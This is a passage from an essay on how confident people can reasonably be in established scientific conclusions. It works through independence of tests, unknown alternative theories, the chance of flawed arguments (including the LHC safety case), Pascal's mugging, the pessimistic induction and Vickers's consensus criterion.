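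### Which part of evolution is in doubt

"Evolution" also refers to more than one claim. One is common descent, which means that humans, chimpanzees, and many other species share ancestors. Others concern mechanisms, such as how much of the change in DNA came from natural selection and how much from genetic drift, in which variants spread or disappear by chance. Biologists treat common descent as a fact, but they still argue about how much each mechanism contributed.

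A biologist might be 60% confident that drift mattered more than selection in the history of some group of genes. The other 40% is her probability that selection mattered at least as much as drift, and the species had a common ancestor either way. None of that 40% goes to separate creation, whose probability can be no higher than the probability she gives to common descent being false.

A sentence such as "biologists still have doubts about evolution" can be true because biologists have doubts about its mechanisms, but the audience may think they doubt common descent. Stating which claim each doubt concerns helps prevent this misunderstanding. For example, a biologist can say that she is unsure how much selection contributed to evolution but has practically no doubt about common descent.

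### Whether the tests are independent

The ten-billion-to-one figure came from multiplying ten likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Lindley complains that statisticians invoke independence "too often" because it keeps things simple, and he stresses that independence always depends on what one is assuming. Here the results must be independent both assuming the claim is true and assuming it is false.

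The second condition is harder to meet. A claim can be false in blatant or subtle ways. Passing the first test makes it less likely that the claim is blatantly false, but it could still be false in a subtle way that would let it pass the next test too.

A formula that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out, the subject of *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), shows how much this can matter. Start with even odds that a law has no exceptions. If it does have exceptions, assume that their rate r could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally probable. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − r)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all the possible rates. After n successes, the probability that the law has no exceptions is

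(n + 1)/(n + 2)

or odds of n + 1 to 1. Ten successes give odds of only 11 to 1. The first has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the second 1.5, but by the tenth the ratio is down to 1.1. By that stage the main alternative is that exceptions are rare, and one more test of the same kind would probably miss a rare exception.

The table below compares three assumptions about ten successful tests, all starting from even odds.

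| Assumption about the tests | Odds on the claim | Residual doubt | A rival with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent, likelihood ratio 10 each | 10 billion to 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| Three are independent, the other seven add nothing | 1,000 to 1 | about 0.1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| One kind of test repeated, exception rate unknown | 11 to 1 | about 8% | 1 in 120 |

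The objection succeeds against anyone who just counts tests, but it is much weaker when the tests are varied and precise. Haldane's model suits bare generalisations, such as "all swans are white", where each new observation is much like the last. But many theories predict exact numbers. If a theory predicts one value out of a thousand that are equally probable under a rival theory, and the measurement gives that value, this single result has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 in the theory's favour.

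Variety helps because a rival that survives one kind of test often fails another. Someone who denies common descent needs one explanation for the disabled vitamin C gene, another for the order of fossils in the rocks and a third for the distribution of species on islands. Most established conclusions rest on evidence of this kind, so for them the first two rows of the table are a better guide than the third. Choosing between those two rows is a matter of judgement, however, and they differ by a factor of ten million. (A flaw shared by all the evidence would limit the odds however many tests there were.)

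### Theories nobody has thought of

To calculate a likelihood ratio, we need to know how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. But "false" covers every alternative, including theories nobody has imagined yet. Bayesian philosophers of science group these unimagined theories into a single hypothesis called the catch-all. Because it is only the claim that none of the known theories is true, it doesn't predict anything in particular.

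Lindley argued about this with two other statisticians, George Barnard and Leonard Savage, in a 1962 discussion that the blog Error Statistics reprints as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Savage said that anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else", and that this usually has a very small probability. Barnard said we do not know the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Lindley replied that his results held provided nothing new turned up, and that he gave new hypotheses some probability ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard pointed out that "choice of letter has an emotional significance", and that ε could be anything up to 1.

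Barnard found a gap in the argument that only a little doubt should remain. Ten billion to one may be the right odds for a theory against the rivals on the list, but no calculation about those rivals can show how much probability to give theories that aren't on it.

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which is 3.2 million times more probable for the careless kitchen than for the careful one and looks like overwhelming evidence of carelessness. But even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about once in 3,000 visits. The inspector starts to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, in which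 case every test would be positive. If she had initially given contaminated strips a probability of 1 in 1,000, and split the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen, the probability that the strips are contaminated would now be about 86%.

Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, apply the same reasoning to an established conclusion. They give a probability of 0.999999 to the Earth being roughly a sphere that rests on nothing, and 1 in 10 million to its being a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. If every photograph from space had shown a planet with four corners, the probability of the sphere would fall to about 1 in 1,000. But someone who had left the tetrahedron out of the calculation because it seemed too silly would still be 99.999% sure of the sphere.

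According to Fitelson and Thomason, people can safely ignore very improbable or unknown theories only if they are certain that no unknown theory makes the evidence very probable, or if at least one known theory already makes it reasonably probable. Fitelson and Thomason suspect that scientists facing a surprising result have often met neither condition.

Established conclusions normally meet the second condition, because the evidence for them is what they predicted. No theory can give the evidence a probability above 1. If the accepted theory gave it a probability of one half, an unknown theory can at most double its odds against the accepted one. The inspector's best hypothesis gave her results a probability of only 0.00032, which left room for an unknown one to gain by a factor of about 3,000. (This works for broad descriptions of the evidence, such as "the measurement agreed with the prediction".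 Any exact set of readings is improbable on every theory.)

A run of successful predictions therefore keeps the catch-all's probability from growing much, but doesn't show how large it was to begin with. An unknown theory that predicts all the same results stays as probable, relative to the accepted theory, as it was at the start. That starting probability has to come from judgement, perhaps informed by how often scientists have had to replace similar theories.

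Philosophers have suggested several ways to handle this. As Wenmackers and Romeijn recount, Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that the catch-all should have no numerical probability. John Earman considered giving each new theory a share of the catch-all's probability, but objected that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares. Wenmackers and Romeijn's own proposal splits the old catch-all into the new theory and whatever remains unimagined, and keeps the ratios between the older theories' probabilities the same.

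If that is right, comparisons are safer than absolute figures. A biologist who says that common descent is vastly more probable than separate creation doesn't have to withdraw the claim when somebody thinks of a third possibility. But if she had said that common descent was 99.99999% probable, she would have implied that the third possibility was extremely improbable before she knew what it was.

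The catch-all is a much bigger problem at the frontier of research, where researchers handle it in different ways. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) concerns a theory that gives every known particle an undiscovered partner. Based on experience with similar cases, it assigns modest probabilities to explanations nobody has thought of, with higher ones for a pessimist about the theory than for an optimist. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines rival theories of consciousness to judge whether AI systems are conscious. It discusses adding an "Unknown Theory X", but the researchers did not know what probability to give it or what it would predict, and they warn that their results reflect only the current theories. Unlike common descent, no single theory of consciousness has a record of successful predictions that could keep the probability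 of unknown alternatives low.

### Doubt in both directions

When doubt is about a quantity, the truth may lie on either side of the best estimate, though people often raise doubt as if it could only favour the sceptic. It is well established that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but the amount of warming is much less certain. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. That range extends twice as far above the best estimate as below it, yet people who say that scientists could be wrong about the amount are often suggesting that the warming will be mild.

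Uncertainty of this kind can even strengthen the case for acting. Suppose, for example, that damage grows with the square of the warming. If warming were certain to be 3°C, the damage would be 9 units. If it were equally likely to be 2°C or 4°C, the average warming would still be 3°C, but the damage would be either 4 or 16 units, which averages 10.

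## The chance that the supporting argument is itself mistaken

Odds such as ten billion to one come from a calculation, and people make mistakes in calculations. For example, a computer can test whether a very large number is prime by running a series of random checks. A non-prime number passes each check at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 84 in a row is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. Cook (2010) points out in *Probability a number is prime* that a bug in the program or a fault in the computer is far more likely. If a bug makes the program answer "prime" every time, running another 84 checks wouldn't make the answer more reliable.

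Scientific arguments can go wrong in the same way. This possibility is a more serious objection to extreme confidence than the point that nobody is certain of anything, because the chance of such a mistake can be estimated, and it is often much higher than the chance of error the scientists calculated.

### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the objection as a formula. Let X be an event, such as a disaster, and let A be the statement that the experts' argument about X is sound. Then

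P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Experts who calculate the chance of a disaster are calculating only P(X|A). They can't fully allow for the possibility that their argument is wrong, because that would take a further argument, which could also be wrong.

Suppose the experts put the chance of the disaster at one in a billion. Their argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is unsound, and if it is, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first term of the formula is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

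A mistake might also have made the experts' figure too high. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but almost any other figure would be higher than one in a billion. Near 100%, allowing for a flaw nearly always lowers confidence. For middling probabilities the correction hardly matters, and might only change 10% to 10.001%.

The argument also applies to itself, since it too could be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and his colleagues are wrong and that people should accept the experts' estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that they are right still brings the total to about one in ten million, a hundred times the experts' figure.

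### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues start their estimate of P(not A) with retractions. Journals had withdrawn about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious flaws must be more common than this, since journals don't retract every flawed paper.

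They also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers take a theory of gravity, build a model of the particular bodies involved, and then do the sums. The argument is sound only if all three are good enough:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations)

Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory but a bad model. They neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, so they expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. For simple calculations, Ord and his colleagues suggest an error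 rate of about 1 in 1,000, based partly on hospital studies in which staff got 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

All these rates are for single papers or pieces of work. They are a reasonable guide to how much to trust one new safety report, but a poor guide to a conclusion that many groups have reached in different ways. A flawed paper can still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula also includes P(X|not A).

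### Particle colliders

Ord and his colleagues wrote their paper shortly before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up. Some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a lump of "strange matter" that converted everything it touched. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar and often more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

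Physicists had already used a version of this argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon flies off at great speed, while a collider's products may move slowly and have more chance to do harm. So the physicists estimated how much strange matter cosmic rays would make by colliding in open space, where it would slow down and end up inside new stars. From the number of stars that explode, they calculated that the risk from the collider was below 2 in a billion per year.

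This argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, which Ord and colleagues say would easily overshadow the estimate. A mistake in the argument would not necessarily mean a disaster, so the comparison is a bit unfair. But for possible mistakes to add less than 2 in a billion to the chance of disaster, the chance of disaster given a mistake would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million, which would be hard to justify.

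The argument turned out to have a flaw that the experts had missed, but their conclusion still held. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and got a limit of one in a trillion per year, 2,000 times lower than the original.

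For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the number of deaths people might accept. The world's population was then 6.5 billion, so a limit of 1,000 expected deaths means the chance of disaster must be below 1.5 in ten million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument, meeting that limit requires the chance of disaster given a flaw to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume it was that low without a substantive argument.

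There is something to say in favour of a low figure, however. The physicists who thought the LHC might make black holes also expected them to evaporate at once. If their theories are wrong, there is less reason to expect black holes in the first place. The safety analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano also had three layers:

1. Several different theories imply that small black holes evaporate quickly.
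2. If they don't evaporate, they probably can't shed their electric charge either. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth long ago.
3. If they are both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

A disaster would require all three layers to fail. If, to use an invented figure, each had a 1% chance of failing even after the earlier ones had failed, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Layers can therefore reduce the risk without any one of them being nearly certain to work.

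It also shows how hard it is to justify much smaller probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who called a low estimate of risk "meaningless" when the assumptions behind it are far more uncertain than the estimate allows. "Meaningless" is too strong, because the calculation still removes one reason to worry, but it does not justify a credence of 10⁻⁴⁰.

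### One flaw behind all the evidence

The same problem affects the evidence for established conclusions, because separate tests can share a flaw. Suppose ten tests support a claim with a combined likelihood ratio of ten billion, but there is a 1% chance that some flaw, such as a contaminated sample that all ten laboratories used, would have produced the same results whether or not the claim was true.

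If the claim is true, let's say that the results were practically certain. If it is false, they could have come about by luck, with a probability of one in ten billion, or through the flaw, with a probability of 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio is therefore about

1 / (0.01 + 0.0000000001) ≈ 100

Someone who started at even odds should now be about 99% confident. A sceptic who started at a million to one against the claim would still be at 10,000 to one against it. Without the flaw, she would have been at 10,000 to one in favour.

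Further tests on the same sample can't raise the likelihood ratio above 100. But a test with a ratio of 10 on a fresh sample would raise it to 1,000. A second large body of evidence, with an independent 1% chance of a flaw, would raise it from 100 to 10,000, and a third would raise it to a million. This is the main reason to be more confident in common descent, which has varied evidence, than in the result of any one experiment.

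Flaws do spread this way. Ord and colleagues mention five prominent papers on protein structure that were all retracted because one data-processing mistake had turned the molecules into their mirror images. Biologists also miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46 for more than 30 years.

However, the 1% in the example must be the chance of a flaw that would produce these particular results, and most flaws wouldn't. Suppose a theory predicts one of a thousand possible readings, and a broken instrument is equally likely to show any of them. A 1% chance that the instrument is broken then adds only 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a false success. Mistakes are more likely to produce a false success when researchers know what answer to expect and stop looking for mistakes once they get it. Ord and his colleagues warn that this bias has affected many famous scientists.

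### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander extended the objection to arguments of every kind in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone who knew nothing else about the election should be much less confident than that, because political scientists get confused, programmers write bugs, and website staff mix up the candidates, all more often than one time in a billion.

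Alexander therefore distinguishes the confidence internal to a model from the confidence a person should have after considering how far to trust the model. If the model is worthless, her confidence in the incumbent should return to its starting point of about 50%. If there is a 1% chance that the model is worthless, her confidence should be about 99.5%.

Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist who calculated that the odds against a living cell assembling by chance were 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one, and gave the same odds in favour of God having created it. Alexander accepts that the sums may be right, but they apply only to proteins coming together at random. The creationist allowed no chance that life began without God in some other way. The possibility of a mistaken argument therefore counts against evolution's opponents at least as much as its supporters. An argument that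 claims to overturn an established conclusion is usually newer and less tested than the conclusion, so it is more likely to contain the mistake.

Alexander also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if a person is only 99% sure an argument is sound, the argument can reduce her probability for a claim by at most a factor of about 100, however small a probability it gives.

### What to believe if the argument fails

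That rule limits only how far a single argument can move someone from what she would have believed without it. She can still be more than 99% confident of something, though people could easily mistake the rule for a ban on that. If she would have put the chance of a collider disaster at one in a million without the argument, and she trusts the argument 99%, she can lower her estimate to about one in 100 million.

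So much depends on P(X|not A), the probability of X if the argument is unsound. The table uses the earlier argument, which gave a probability of one in a billion and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound.

| Chance of X if the argument is unsound | Total chance of X |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

The election model is like the top row, because nothing else was known about the race. Established conclusions are usually more like the bottom row. If geneticists discovered that they had misunderstood the disabled vitamin C gene, biologists would lose one argument for common descent but would still have the fossils and the island species.

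The same point applies to lotteries. In the comments on *Advancing Certainty* (2010), a post by LessWrong user komponisto, readers discuss whether the chance of a miscalculation makes a lottery ticket a good buy. One replies that it doesn't, because a wrong calculation is no evidence that the ticket will win. Someone who distrusts her arithmetic should fall back on her general knowledge that almost everyone who plays a lottery loses.

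### Why one cap can't fit every claim

Some people respond by capping their confidence at a fixed level, such as 99%. This leads to contradictions. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, someone who is at most 99% confident that any given ticket will lose must give each ticket at least a 1% chance of winning. Those chances add up to at least 1,000%, when they should add up to 100%. Alexander makes an exception for lotteries for this reason, and says that his argument doesn't rule out very high confidence in general.

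A cap also counts the same doubt many times. A comment on the LessWrong post *Epsilon is not a probability, it's a cop-out* gives the example of 100 events that each seem to have a one in a billion chance. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a basic error, in which case each event would have a 1 in 10 chance. Allowing for the error gives each event a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Treating the events as independent would then give about a 1% chance that at least one happens. The actual chance is at most about 1 in 1,000, because practically all of it depends on the same error.

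Very strong evidence is also quite ordinary. Xu, in *Strong Evidence is Common*, describes telling someone his name. Before he spoke, the odds against his being called Mark Xu were at least a million to one. Afterwards the listener would probably have accepted a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said so. His two words had therefore shifted the odds by a factor of 20 million. (The listener still ends up only about 95% confident, so strong evidence doesn't always mean extreme confidence.)

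*Advancing Certainty* answered Yudkowsky, who had said he couldn't make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. Komponisto thinks this test is misleading, because anyone who made a million statements would get tired and careless, and that has nothing to do with how strong the evidence was for the first one. Doubt about a model needs reasons like any other belief, and "science has been wrong before" is not enough. We should find out why it was wrong and check whether the same mistake could apply now.

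This is right about tiredness, but it requires too much of the doubter. If similar arguments have often failed, we have reason to doubt an argument even when nobody can find the flaw in it, just as a programmer should expect bugs in code that looks fine. It is difficult to choose which past arguments are similar enough to count.

A high probability can also come from very little information. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, another LessWrong post, discusses two satellites that may be about to collide. If the tracking data are poor enough, the calculated chance of a collision becomes tiny, because satellites on nearly random paths will almost certainly miss each other. Commenters reply that this is no more paradoxical than expecting to lose a lottery. They are right, but one good measurement could change the figure completely. Confidence in an established conclusion is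 much harder to shift, because it comes from a lot of evidence.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

For most purposes, a remaining doubt of one in a million makes no difference. Ord and colleagues say that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire isn't worth further thought, but that the same chance of a billion deaths is. That risk amounts to 1,000 deaths on average.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about the risks of AI, similarly argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the lower the probability at which people should take a warning seriously. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned in 1986 that it might not be safe to launch, but managers went ahead and seven astronauts died. The paper also considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can demand anything by threatening a large enough disaster. It replies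 that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection for risks that really are tiny.

A fixed minimum probability makes the mugging worse. As a commenter on *Epsilon is not a probability, it's a cop-out* points out, someone who rounds every tiny probability up to one in a million will pay the mugger, then pay again after the mugger has failed to prove his powers. Ord and colleagues have a better answer for actions with no plausible way of causing a catastrophe. Dropping a pencil might destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. A collider was different because physicists could describe how it might do harm and could avoid the risk by leaving it off.

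Yudkowsky refuses to multiply tiny probabilities by huge stakes when choosing large projects, and thinks anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance is almost certain to fail. One can agree with him and still ask for another check of a safety report, which takes much less work than a career. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he adds that people should first make sure the probability really is tiny. His example is Enrico Fermi, who dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium as a "remote possibility". When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent, and Rabi replied that this wasn't remote if they might die of it. Yudkowsky thinks even ten percent was too low, because nothing in the physics of the time made a chain reaction unlikely.

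## What the history of overturned theories shows

Nobody can calculate how much probability to leave for theories that no one has thought of yet, so the natural guide is history. If scientists have often had to give up theories that seemed secure, a one-in-a-million doubt about current theories looks far too small.

### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction. Its best-known source, Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), lists about a dozen theories that worked well in their day but that scientists now think are false. Among them are the theories that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, that a fluid called caloric makes things hot, and that a medium called the ether carries light through empty space. Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, half a dozen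 others don't. Today's theories are successful too, so by the same reasoning most of them are probably false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* questions where the six-to-one ratio came from and how theories should be counted. Laudan's list includes three kinds of ether and two theories of heat, and he didn't choose its entries at random. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi drew a random sample of 40 theories from a collection of 124. Scientists still accepted 72% of them, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%. That is much better than Laudan's ratio, but it doesn't support very high confidence, since 15% is 150 times the 0.1% doubt that 99.9% confidence allows.

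A sceptic doesn't need Laudan's ratio. In *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Fahrbach distinguishes a strong version of the argument, in which most of today's successful theories will be overturned, from a weak version, in which only a significant fraction will, such as 20%. The weak version is much easier to support with examples and would still greatly reduce our confidence. If a fifth of today's successful theories were false and we had no idea which, we should give each a credence of only 80%.

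We usually have some idea which theories are likely to be overturned, because scientists have tested some far more thoroughly than others. The philosopher Peter Lewis's argument helps show why this matters. Suppose that only 1 theory in 50 is true, that every true theory is successful, and that 5% of false theories are too. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are then true and successful, and 49 are false and successful. About 71% of the successful theories are false, even though success is a good test that rules out 95% of false theories. Lewis concludes that a long list of successful but false theories doesn't undermine success as a sign of truth. It may only mean that true theories used to be rare.

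That alone wouldn't reassure someone who wants to know whether a particular successful theory is true, but a harder test should. If only 1 false theory in 10,000 could pass, an average of about 0.1 false theories would pass along with the 20 true ones, so more than 99% of the theories that passed would be true. Caloric and phlogiston passed some tests, but we can learn little from their failure about theories that have passed far more severe ones.

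### Stanford's version

The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding Our Grasp*, shifted attention from theories to the people who think of them. His cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity, such as Charles Darwin's proposal that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive cells. According to a review by Votsis, Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the day supported about as well as the theories they held. They chose the best of the theories they had thought of, which didn't include the one that was later accepted.

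The history of overturned theories shows that the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the known theories is true, has been correct before. This history is a particular problem for scientists who accept a theory because they have ruled out every other explanation they can think of.

However, the argument doesn't show how different the missing theory will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if new theories tend to keep much of what the old ones claimed, the successors we haven't imagined won't differ radically from today's theories. An unknown theory of heredity might change how biologists think about genes, but it would be very surprising if it denied that cells carry hereditary information in their DNA. So Stanford's argument needs Laudan's as well, and both depend on how much of an old theory scientists discard when they replace it.

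### What survives when a theory falls

Much of an overturned theory often survives. Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects while believing light was a vibration in the ether. Physicists later dropped the ether, but his equations reappear in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. In 1900 the mathematician Henri Poincaré used this example to answer people who saw the history of science as only "ruins accumulated on ruins". He thought the equations described real relations between things, and that scientists had been wrong only about what those things were.

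In the 1990s the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed this into a general reply to Laudan. They distinguish the parts of an old theory that produced its successes from the parts that didn't, and argue that the first kind survived. Pierre-Simon Laplace, for instance, believed that heat was a fluid called caloric when he predicted the speed of sound in air, but Psillos argues that the prediction didn't depend on that belief.

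Stanford objects that hindsight makes it too easy to credit an old theory's success to its true parts. If philosophers use today's theories to identify both the true parts and the parts that made the theory work, the two will naturally match. Psillos replies that people can sometimes identify the working parts in advance. Before Einstein had a replacement for Newton's theory of gravity, he accepted that Newton's theory correctly explained 531 arcseconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit.

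That answers Stanford in some cases, but it doesn't help much with current theories. Alai admits in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* that scientists generally can't tell which parts of a theory were essential until later research shows that some of it was false. We can therefore be confident that something in a successful theory will last without knowing what. To be very confident in one particular claim, we need some other way to pick it out.

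### How recent most science is

Fahrbach's reply is that the famous failures come from a small, early part of science. The number of scientific articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for the past three centuries. With growth this steady, the share of all articles that appeared during the last n doublings is

1 − 1/2ⁿ

If the doubling time is 20 years, the period from 1970 to 2010 covers two doublings and accounts for 75% of everything scientists had published by 2010. By direct count, scientists had published about 3 million articles by 1915 and 60 to 80 million by 2010. Fahrbach concludes that at least 95% of all scientific work took place after 1915, and at least 80% after 1950. But scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, during the first 5% of that work.

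Fahrbach finds practically no changes among the most successful theories over the last 50 to 80 years. The theories he cites include evolution, the germ theory of disease and the claim that the brain is a network of neurons.

Fahrbach admits that "most successful" is a vague idea, and it might just mean "not yet overturned". To get around this problem, he looks at the theories that replaced the failed ones in the fields on Laudan's list. Where a failed theory has a clear replacement, as phlogiston and the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy do, the replacement has been stable for decades. This is a fairer test, because Laudan chose those fields for their failures.

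Counting articles is a crude way to measure evidence. Researchers can split one result into several papers, and the philosopher Florian Müller argues that later work in a field usually achieves less per article than the early work did. Brad Wray raises the more serious objection that someone in 1890 or 1950 could also have said that most research was recent and that most of the recent theories had not been overturned.

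Fahrbach's formula supports Wray here because it gives the same result in any year. If the doubling time is always 20 years, 95% of all research is always less than about 86 years old. Physicists could have said this in 1900, just before relativity and quantum mechanics, so the large share of recent work can't by itself show that today's theories are safer.

The difference has to be in the evidence. In a later preprint, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach argues that the best current theories have passed far more tests, and more varied and precise ones, than any refuted theory did. He concedes that scientists rarely set out to retest an accepted theory, but argues that they also test it whenever they use it, since a false theory would sooner or later give wrong results. He leaves out fundamental physics because he thinks that even extremely successful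 theories there may be false.

If that is right, Wray's imaginary scientist of 1890 used the same words as Fahrbach but had less evidence for them. But some theories of 1890 did have strong evidence, so we still need a way to tell in advance which theories have enough.

### Vickers's criterion

The philosopher Peter Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes a test that people can use without studying the evidence themselves. He says that a claim will last for as long as science does if it meets two conditions:

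1. At least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a scientific fact, and would state it without caveats or hedges.
2. Those scientists form a large, international community with a real diversity of perspectives.

According to Vickers, scientists have never overturned a claim that met both criteria. Claims that fall short may also last, so the test can identify safe claims but not unsafe ones.

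In the interview *When is a Fact a Fact?* (Bacevic and Vickers), Vickers explains that he chose 95% because complete agreement never happens in science and 80% would be a weak consensus. Individual scientists can be rash or stubborn, but these differences cancel out in a large community, so getting nearly everyone to agree takes an enormous amount of evidence. On this view, Albert Michelson's confident remarks about physics in 1903 are poor evidence against the 95% test, because they show what one physicist thought rather than what 95% of physicists would have called a fact.

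Vickers also points to cases where new instruments let people check a consensus directly. Chemists agreed that the benzene molecule was a six-sided ring, and biologists agreed that DNA was a double helix, before microscopes could show either. In every such case, Vickers says, the consensus turned out to be right. This is good evidence that agreement can track the truth, since the instruments could have shown otherwise. (It also weakens Stanford's argument for these claims, because biologists no longer have to infer the shape of DNA by ruling out other shapes.)

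Vickers's main opponent is the historian Naomi Oreskes, who defends trust in science but writes that "scientific truths are perishable". He replies that nobody seriously expects people in 50 years to say, "People used to believe that smoking causes cancer." Oreskes's view suits broad theories better than claims like the one about smoking.

Most of Vickers's examples are fairly narrow. He regards it as a fact that South America split from Africa about 140 million years ago, but says scientists can seriously disagree about why. He also thinks claims in the social sciences rarely qualify, partly because people disagree about what the words mean. *The Historical Challenge to Future-Proof Science* notes in its abstract that most of his examples concern things people can observe, at least in a broad sense, while the usual philosophical doubts are about things people can't observe.

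### Continental drift and vindicated mavericks

The history of continental drift looks like a counterexample. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. For decades most geologists in the United States rejected the idea, and a survey of them might have shown a near-consensus that continents don't move. In the 1960s new evidence from the sea floor changed most geologists' minds, and satellites have since measured the movement.

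Opinion was more divided elsewhere. In South Africa, Alexander du Toit collected evidence that rocks and fossils there matched those of South America. In Britain, Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents. The rejection of drift therefore failed both of Vickers's conditions, and a geologist who had looked abroad could have discovered this at the time. The case supports requiring a consensus to be international.

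People who distrust consensus often cite lists of scientists whose colleagues ridiculed them until they turned out to be right. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, Scott Alexander checked the first ten names on one popular list and judged that only about a third fit the story. Geologists did scorn J Harlen Bretz for decades for saying that a gigantic flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington. For about thirty years, astronomers ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about electrically charged gas in space. But the list also claimed that physicists bitterly opposed Christian Doppler for two decades, although an experiment confirmed his effect within three years and he went on to head an institute in Vienna.

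It seemed to Alexander that recognition took perhaps ten years on average, and very rarely as long as thirty. His check was quick and relied partly on short online biographies, and the compiler of the list disputed it. A list of vindicated mavericks also can't show how often a consensus is right, because it leaves out the mavericks who were wrong. Still, the compiler was looking for dramatic cases, and Alexander gave six of the first ten no credit.

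Alexander gave half a point to Ernst Chladni, who argued in the 1790s that meteorites come from space. Many scholars had dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as peasant superstition, and within about ten years most had changed their minds. This looks more like a real reversal of expert opinion. Vickers could reply that the community was small and mostly European, but then his argument would depend mostly on the second condition.

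### Objections to the criterion

The second condition is also the vaguest. If nobody says beforehand how much diversity is enough, a defender can dismiss any overturned consensus as not diverse enough, and the claim that the criterion has never failed becomes circular. Vickers comes close to this when he says in his book that nineteenth-century physics doesn't count because about 99% of the physicists were men. For this to be a good answer, he would have to show that having so few women left physicists with too few different ideas about physics. The same standard would also mean that hardly any claim qualified before universities admitted women, so the perfect record would be much shorter than "the entire history of science".

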